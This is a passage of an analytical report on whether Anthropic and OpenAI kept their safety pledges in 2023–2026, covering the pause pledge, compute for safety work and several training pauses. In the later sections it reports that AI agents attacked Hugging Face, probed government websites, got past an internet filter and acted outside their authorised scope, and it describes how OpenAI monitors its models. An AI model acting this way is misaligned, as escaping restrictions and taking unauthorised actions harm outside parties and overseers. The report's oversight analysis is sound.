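This objection is stronger on credibility than on incentives. Rivals would benefit from an unconditional pledge by Anthropic whatever they did, so it gave them little reason to offer anything in return. A conditional promise can reward them for taking care, which helps in Han and colleagues' model as long as the prize is distant. Anthropic's appendix weakens this incentive by making the reward for one careful rival depend on how all the others behave.

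Williams and Freund argue in their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that the footnote had already made the older commitments conditional. If they are right, Anthropic withdrew less than its critics believe.

Their reading of the text is right, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The footnote applied only if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to. Anthropic didn't claim in the new policy or the announcement that this condition had been met. It therefore used its general power to amend the policy, not the exception it had written in advance. That power would have allowed it to remove any commitment for any reason.

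The fairest verdict on Anthropic's pause pledge is probably "rewritten before it binds". Anthropic hadn't trained or released a model in breach of the pledge, and it followed its published procedure for making changes. But "a public commitment not to train or deploy" ordinarily means more than an intention that lasts until the next version. Readers who took the words at face value can reasonably complain, even if a careful legal reading would have warned them that the pledge could change.

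### How far competition explains the rewrite

Anthropic gives several reasons for version 3.0 of its safety framework, and only some of them concern competitors. The first is that its danger thresholds were unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

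On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence. That admission fits Karnofsky's emphasis on design flaws. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic changed the promise because its models were getting close to triggering it.

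Unclear thresholds can explain why Anthropic replaced fixed lists of safeguards with broader arguments about safety, but not why the duty to delay now depends on competitors. A company with no rivals could respond to an ambiguous test by waiting for a better one.

Anthropic also blames the slow progress of regulation and a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth. These reasons are partly about competition too, because a law that bound every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing. The fourth reason, that one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, depends less on competition. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights as "currently not possible", which would be true even without competition. Under the old policy, though, Anthropic would have had to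 wait until the safeguard was available, and waiting is a much greater disadvantage when a company has rivals.

The appendix is the best evidence of what Anthropic would have done without competition. Anthropic still promises that, where it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can show that the risk is contained. It drops that promise if the lead disappears.

This is still only a stated intention, and it commits Anthropic to little if the company never expects to have such a lead. No known event ties the rewrite to a particular rival's release. Anthropic also loosened inconvenient rules in 2024 and 2025 without giving competition as the reason. Competition very likely explains why the pause became conditional, but it explains much less of the rest of the rewrite, including the new reports and the looser definitions of danger.

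### Shaya Zarkesh's criticism

Nine months later, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (published on 26 November and updated on 1 December), Zarkesh (2026) gave reasons for leaving Anthropic after almost two years. Zarkesh had worked on reinforcement learning and then led a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's safety policies gave way "in the name of competitive pressures", citing the removal of the unilateral pause commitment and a reversal over customer data.

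The policy texts mostly support the first example. Version 2.2 contains a general commitment that version 3.0 lacks, and Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. But "removal" is a slight overstatement, because version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay alone if it has a clear lead. Zarkesh supports the point with a link to the GovAI analysis and doesn't describe any internal discussion of the rewrite, so the letter adds a former employee's judgment but no new evidence about the company's motives.

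The second example is zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't store what business customers send to its models. According to Zarkesh, the company decided to end the arrangement, then reversed that decision. Stored data could help Anthropic detect misuse, so the reversal may have weakened its safeguards, but it didn't break the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't require Anthropic to keep customers' data, and the related roadmap goal was only to complete an internal report, which the company had done by April.

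Zarkesh also describes a longer change in strategy, in which Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. The policy doesn't show what people inside the company believed, but it now includes a plan for what Anthropic would do if it were in the lead, and it doesn't promise to avoid taking the lead.

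Zarkesh argues in the letter that Anthropic justifies its own speed by distrusting other developers, and so has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. The letter doesn't apply this argument to the appendix, where it has a serious consequence. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful. If it is too pessimistic about even one of them, it never has to delay on those grounds, and can sincerely believe it has kept its word. An independent body that assessed every developer's safeguards could reduce this bias, but Anthropic would have to agree to accept its findings.

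## How much compute and staff safety work received

Developers rarely promise safety researchers a specific amount of compute or staff. The Seoul signatories, for example, offered only "sufficient resources". OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for safety research, the best-known exception, included a figure, but people still disagree about whether the company kept it.

### The pledge of July 2023

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. They planned to solve the main technical problems within four years by building an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person and running it on vast amounts of compute.

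OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states its compute pledge in two ways. OpenAI first introduces the new team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it pledges "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. OpenAI calls the team its main research bet but expects many other teams to contribute.

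Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post left out "to date" from its report of the pledge, so readers could easily have thought OpenAI was promising a fifth of all the compute it would obtain by 2027.

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got a much smaller share through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

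Researchers could also request extra chips between budget meetings, but these sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

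In 2026, the New Yorker put the team's share of OpenAI's compute at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. Older chips do less work per hour, so a share counted in chips would overstate the team's computing power. The figure is approximate because the summary doesn't give the baseline, which could be OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or its growing total.

The anonymous sources had good reason to withhold their names, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares that former employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman later said that OpenAI had never done so and that he hadn't known about the provision. But people close to a research team may exaggerate how badly it was treated, since most researchers want more chips than they get. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) reports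 that OpenAI's research leaders were ranking about 300 projects by late 2025, so a refused request alone is weak evidence that a team was treated badly.

Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had resigned in protest and so was hardly neutral, but he had led the team and knew what it received. In the parts of their reply that Kahn quotes, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thank Leike and don't dispute the shortage. The evidence that the team received far less than 20% is strong, but the evidence for exactly 1–2% is weaker.

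The leaders' reasons for refusing are less certain. Five sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence after Altman returned. That would make a change of leadership part of the cause. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the start, which suggests that OpenAI never had a realistic plan to provide it. Leike's remark about products is consistent with competitive pressure, but none of these accounts links a refusal to a rival's release.

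There is clearer evidence that competition later affected how OpenAI distributed compute. In the Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees described a shift of resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT. Altman had declared a "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's model on independent tests. People close to the company said researchers outside language models often had compute requests refused or got too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that long-term research still received most of the company's compute. These accounts concern research in general, so they don't show that safety researchers lost more than others.

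### What 20% would have required

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The difference between the possible readings is enormous when a company is growing quickly. Assume that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge and that its capacity tripled every year. The growth rate is an assumption chosen for illustration, not an estimate of what OpenAI actually had. Running one unit for a year gives one unit-year, so the total over four years is:

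100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 unit-years

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A fifth of all compute as it grows | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 compute, held throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| The same 20 units spread evenly, 5 a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

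Many people remember the promise as a fifth of all compute, but it covered only compute "secured to date." A fifth of all compute would have meant 540 units for alignment research in the fourth year, more than five times everything the company had at the start. The second reading is probably the most natural, because most people would expect a project given a fifth of a company's chips for four years to keep them for the whole period. Under that reading, the project would still end up with only 2% of the company's total compute.

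These shares depend on the assumed growth. If capacity doubled each year instead, the total would be 1,500 unit-years, and reserving 20 units throughout would take 5.3% of that. With no growth, it would take 20%. "Secured" is also ambiguous. It could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, in which case the pledge would cover more than a fifth of the capacity running in July 2023.

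The team lasted about ten months. If the New Yorker's figure refers to the first year's 100 units, the team used between 0.8 and 1.7 unit-years. It would have received 16.7 unit-years by holding 20 units throughout, or 4.2 under the even spread. The reported share would fit only the reading that leaves nearly all the compute until the fourth year, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before then.

### Who the compute was for

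OpenAI described the pledge differently in a 2024 letter to US senators. It said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period", and had always meant this for safety efforts across the company. It said it was still upholding the commitment but gave no figures.

The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, so compute used by another team could count towards the pledge. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which is narrower than AI safety. It also described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse. If OpenAI now counts those efforts towards the 20%, it has broadened the promise.

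The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge in a literal sense. On any ordinary reading of the announcement, the fairest verdict for the Superalignment team itself is "cut". The wider pledge is still pending, but there are fewer limits on what OpenAI can count towards it. Nobody outside the company can tell without its records whether other teams have already made up the difference.

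### Where other safety teams went

Superalignment is one of several safety teams that large AI companies have closed, split up or merged. These changes had different effects on the people who did the work:

| Team | Type of change | Where the staff or work went |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society (2023) | Closure with layoffs | A separate office continued to set rules for responsible AI |
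| Meta, Responsible AI (2023) | Reassignment | Mostly to teams building generative AI |
| OpenAI, Superalignment (2024) | Reassignment | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (2024) | Reassignment | Other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (2026) | Disbandment | Its leader became chief futurist and later left |
| OpenAI, safety systems (July 2026) | Merger with research | The teams continued under an interim head |
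| OpenAI, Preparedness (July 2026) | Reassignment; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Senior staff responsible for separate risks |

Only the Microsoft case clearly involved laying off the team. In most of the other cases, the company kept at least some of the people but changed whom they reported to. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research, the second time in less than two years that it had put the organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Mia Glaese became vice president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left.

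OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. According to the Financial Times, the company broke up this team in late July, a few weeks after OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded" the team and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that division of responsibilities, and no one appears to have lost a job. The disagreement is mainly over whether several specialists under one executive still count as a team.

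There is a reasonable case for such mergers, because a specialist who joins a project early can prevent problems that a separate team would find only at the end. Chen said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes argued in 2024 that folding Superalignment into the wider research organisation might help, but also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

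The drawback is that the same leader then has to weigh safety against faster research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that an independent team can counterbalance the people whose job is to make models more capable. A reassigned researcher may also spend less time on safety without anyone recording a cut. For example, a company that moved all 25 members of a full-time safety team to jobs where they spent half their time on safety would keep the same number of people but lose the equivalent of 12.5 full-time safety researchers.

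Departures reduce the safety staff more directly if the company doesn't replace the people who leave. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who left OpenAI in the months before Superalignment closed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company lost four more people in 2026: Heidecke; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Bakalar was reportedly its only dedicated ethicist and stayed less than a year.

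OpenAI was losing senior people in many areas. The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who left during 2026, including the chief revenue officer. Altman had also told staff to cut back on "side quests", and the company closed its video app Sora. OpenAI hasn't published staff numbers for each department before and after these changes, which would be needed to show that safety lost more than other work.

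### The larger figures of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Altman told a reporter that OpenAI had redirected a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View. In late September, Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). Anthropic also reassigned staff when it delayed models in 2026.

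OpenAI had published another figure in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that monitoring its models uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large variations between tasks. Inference is the running of a model, as opposed to the calculations that update it in training. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning and can alert staff. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation, and whenever Astra, then its newest model, uses tools at all.

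This 20% is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge. According to the headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, AI companies are dedicating 20% of their resources to alignment, but the article explains that the figure isn't 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Fortune (2026) describes it more accurately as an additional burden on "aspects of training".

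A share moved, an overhead and a pledged allocation measure different things. Suppose a developer now has 1,000 units of compute, had 100 when it made a pledge, and until recently used 30 for safety. It also runs 200 units of inference that need monitoring:

| Statement | Calculation | Compute involved |
|---|---|---:|
| "We moved 5–10% of our compute to safety" | 5–10% of 1,000 | 50–100 units more than before |
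| "Monitoring adds 20%" | 20% of 200 | 40 units |
| "We pledged 20% of the compute we had" | 20% of 100 | 20 units |

In this example, the smallest percentage produces the largest amount because it applies to the largest base. A share moved to safety describes a change, so outsiders also need to know the starting point. Here, safety would rise from 30 units to between 80 and 130. Monitoring overhead depends on how much work the company monitors, so it grows with training and shrinks when training stops. A pledged allocation sets aside a fixed amount for a purpose, regardless of how much other work the company does.

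The two figures from 2026 may also overlap, because monitoring could account for some of the compute that Chen described. Monitoring alone would use 5% of OpenAI's compute if a quarter of all its compute were monitored inference, and 10% if half were. The company didn't disclose how much it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can't check this. OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

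If Chen's figure is right, the old pledge may now be quite easy to meet in total. If capacity tripled every year, OpenAI would have 2,700 units in the fourth year, and 5% of that is 135. At that rate, safety work would use 80 unit-years in about seven months, the same total as 20 units used for four years under the original pledge. To meet the pledge this way, OpenAI would have to count monitoring and other safety work as superintelligence alignment, which is debatable. The compute would also have arrived after the team that needed it had gone.

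Chen oversees OpenAI's research and should know how it divides its compute, but he gave the figure while defending the company after a series of security failures. It is also unclear how long the shift will last and whether "computing resources" means all of OpenAI's compute or only what its researchers use. The monitoring estimate is more useful, because OpenAI specified what it covers and admitted that it varies.

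OpenAI published its most detailed allocation data in September. On 7 August, it had found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it moved the model to more secure systems. The following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2% and offset about 85% of the decline, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. With *A* for the chips that Astra-class models had at first and *O* for those of the others, these percentages imply:

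0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *O* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

Astra-class models started with about a quarter of the compute in the data. OpenAI's restriction substantially reduced their compute, but the total fell by only about 2% because most of the chips went to other models. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, but the figures break compute down by model, so they don't show how much went to safety.

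These data are more credible than a general assurance, partly because they don't make the company look good. They also show that OpenAI can track its chips week by week, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could measure how much compute goes to safety.

### What outsiders would need to check

To verify a pledge like the one from 2023, outsiders would need the following figures every quarter:

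- The developer's total compute, and its total on the date of the pledge, in a unit that adjusts for the age of the chips.
- The compute that safety work actually used, with separate figures for alignment research, tests of dangerous capabilities, and monitoring.
- The compute that safety researchers requested and the share that managers refused, with the same figures for other teams.
- The number of full-time staff on each kind of safety work, counting a person who divides their time as a fraction.

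The developer would have to define these categories when it made the pledge, so that it couldn't later count the filters on a popular product as alignment research. It could keep the totals confidential by publishing only ratios and letting an independent auditor check them against its internal records. For OpenAI's pledge, an auditor would mainly need to know how much compute the company had secured by 5 July 2023, what it has counted towards the 20% since then, and what it plans to provide by July 2027.

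The figures on refused requests would also help show whether a shortage or competition led to the refusals. If managers refused more requests from every team in the same quarter, a lack of chips would be the most likely explanation. Competition would be much more plausible if they refused more safety requests just after a rival's release while product teams got what they asked for.

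## When developers accepted a cost for safety

In 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US military at the risk of losing its business there, and both Anthropic and OpenAI held back training or releases for safety reasons. Neither company, then, always put competition first. But restraint and promise-keeping should be counted separately, because a company can hold back without having promised to and can keep a promise without giving anything up.

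### Anthropic's refusal at the Pentagon

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war and head of the Pentagon, directed officials to include an "any lawful use" term in AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

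The contract at stake was worth $200 million, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). The figure may be unreliable, because the blog wrongly says Anthropic refused all military use. The government's response put much more than that contract at risk. On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. The designation also allowed the government to stop its contractors and their suppliers from using Claude, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Within hours of the government cutting Anthropic off, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to the news aggregator Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

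Hegseth had relied on two laws, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out on AI policy. The court permanently barred the government from enforcing it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the majority held that hostile intent was not required, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order.

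A majority of the D.C. Circuit found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA also requires malicious intent. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, but the restrictions stay in force unless it wins.

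In Han and colleagues' model, penalties help pledges last because they fall on whoever breaks a pledge. Here the government penalised Anthropic for keeping its limits, and a rival gained a customer. Anthropic still held its position, so this is probably the clearest case of a developer accepting a loss to keep a limit it had already set.

It is less clear that Anthropic was keeping a promise. The limits were contract terms that restricted its customers, and nothing prevented the company from changing them, as it had already changed others. In the same week that it defended these limits, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, through Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect the day Amodei met Hegseth. One possible explanation is that competition mainly threatens promises that would slow a developer down. Refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic revenue but didn't delay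 any of its models, whereas a pause would have. Two decisions by one company are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it.

### Two pauses in August

OpenAI slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it suspended some reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. The two-week suspension covered RL that prepared its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August.

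Other work continued, and most of the chips freed from Astra that month went to other models. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the large run went ahead.

OpenAI had a written reason for caution under its Preparedness Framework once it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. But the framework calls for safeguards during development and doesn't prescribe a pause, and OpenAI didn't formally classify Astra as Critical until 1 September. The hold was consistent with the framework, but it is hard to say the framework required it.

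Anthropic's pause also followed security failures. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, after three incidents it disclosed in July. It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks and reassigned 150 engineers. By 1 September, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained off.

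Anthropic's safety policy didn't clearly require the pause. The policy's appendix on competitors covers only "highly capable" models, and Anthropic didn't say it was pausing under that appendix.

Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Each pause probably reduced the other company's competitive disadvantage, since both companies had restricted their training. The pauses don't look coordinated, though. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, and Anthropic disclosed its own about two weeks later, when most of it was over, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on a pause it didn't know about.

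### OpenAI's wider pause and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models where they had tools, such as the ability to browse or run code. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so both those incidents and the filter bypass may have contributed.

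The pause had no fixed length. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and its wording allowed it to keep working on less capable models. In an essay two months later, OpenAI said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), which gives no figure for that cost.

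The pause had probably ended, at least in part, by mid-November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes plans for the evaluators OpenAI brought in then to study models during training, with one focusing on the company's largest RL run. Those plans would make little sense if OpenAI expected to keep that training paused.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised on 28 September. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a delay to early research, because the product had a launch date and the company gave up the expected revenue. It could still sell the original Astra, which reduced the loss.

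By then OpenAI had formally classed Astra as Critical, so its framework clearly required sufficient safeguards during development. The September pause is therefore the best candidate for a written commitment that worked. But OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are sufficient, and a company whose agents had just escaped their restrictions would have had good reasons to pause even without a framework.

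### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The company had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

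Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The first group may overlap with the 150 engineers reassigned in August, so adding these figures could count some people twice.

Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale during the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Anthropic had separately paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of online commentary. Eadicicco also reported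 a pause in releases.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, or 13 weeks, the delay would use up:

6 / 13 ≈ 46% of the lead

If smaller projects recovered two of the six weeks, the loss would fall to 31%. The actual loss depends on a lead that outsiders can't measure and on how much of the research needed the new model. In early December, the delay was still in force, and Amodei had said Anthropic would extend it if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

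### Restraint without a promise

The slowdowns give different results depending on whether one counts restraint or kept promises:

| Slowdown | Known cost | Over by early December? | Did an earlier written commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of some RL, and a delay to its largest run | Yes | Not clearly; its framework asked for safeguards |
| Anthropic, August | Several weeks of higher-risk RL | Mostly, by 1 September | No |
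| OpenAI, September pause | "Real competitive cost", no figure | Probably, at least in part | Arguably, if safeguards were insufficient |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | An October product launch | Unclear | Possibly |
| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks of pretraining | No | No |

All five cases involved some restraint, but only OpenAI's are plausible examples of a company keeping a written promise. In February, Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause, and its later policy leaves pauses voluntary.

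The November delay, in which Anthropic stopped pretraining until its security improved, closely resembles what the old pledge would have required in some circumstances. The two differ in who can hold the company to a pause. Under the old policy, a danger threshold was supposed to trigger the pause and a stated security standard was supposed to end it. Anthropic now decides for itself when to pause and when to resume. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

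Rivals who see that Anthropic gave up six weeks should be somewhat more willing to believe that it cares about safety, but they can infer little about whether it will wait next time. Critics who predicted that Anthropic would never pause once it had dropped the pledge were too pessimistic.

### Other reasons to slow down

Security failures explain the August and September pauses quite well. These pauses show that developers may stop after something visibly goes wrong, which is easier to justify to staff and investors than stopping because of a forecast. Safety frameworks are supposed to take effect earlier, when a model becomes dangerous but before it does harm. Only Anthropic's November delay was not immediately caused by an incident, and even then the summer's failures may have persuaded the company to raise its standards.

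Legal exposure explains the timing less well, because California sued OpenAI in mid-November, after the company had paused. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI could have foreseen lawsuits in August, and stopping risky training would have limited further harm. Fear of liability and concern for safety would have led to the same decision, so the pauses alone don't show which mattered more. Public attention also increased after the attack, so the pauses don't show how much public pressure mattered either.

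Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. UA.News describes the listing as the largest public offering in history. Shareholders could push a company to grow faster or to avoid a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose 8% to $99 after the announcement, according to the Financial Times figures in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). If investors welcomed the delay, it may have cost the company less than Amodei implied, though a single day's price also reflects other news. The listing can't explain the August pause, which came months earlier.

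A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic holds back to win support for rules that would burden its rivals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that established developers could write rules to suit themselves because they can afford large legal teams. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which gave critics another argument. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

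Amodei's published proposals only partly fit the charge of regulatory capture. He wants the law to cover frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, to let states impose stricter rules, and to leave developers liable for harm even if they comply. These terms would burden Anthropic as much as its largest rivals. The economist Alex Tabarrok also argues that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public. Still, a company that expects regulation anyway would benefit from shaping it, and a six-week delay could help it gain credibility without giving up much.

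A developer that had to wait for chips or wasn't ready to train its next model could describe the wait as a safety measure. Nothing indicates that Anthropic did this, and the transfer of senior staff suggests a real change in priorities. An auditor could check by comparing the company's chip deliveries and internal schedule from October with what it announced in November.

### Releases after the September calls

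In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that developers must "slow the pace" at which they improve AI. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Reuters. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, and some critics contrasted Google's progress with Amodei's appeals for restraint. Investors also kept funding expansion, as Anthropic's listing shows.

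Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead a "race to the top" on safety also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

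Amodei replies that he never proposed to stop. He wrote in September that progress would "still seem fast", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would discover that it was wrong.

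Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI points to the cost of its September pause and complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

The releases are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they look. Opus 5.5 reached customers ten days after the essay, so most of its training must have come before it, and its release is little evidence of whether Anthropic later slowed down. A better test would compare the company's training runs with the schedule it had before September. The postponed pretraining, which took effect about two months after the essay, is the first publicly known change of that kind at Anthropic after the essay was published.

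### The promise to admit outside evaluators

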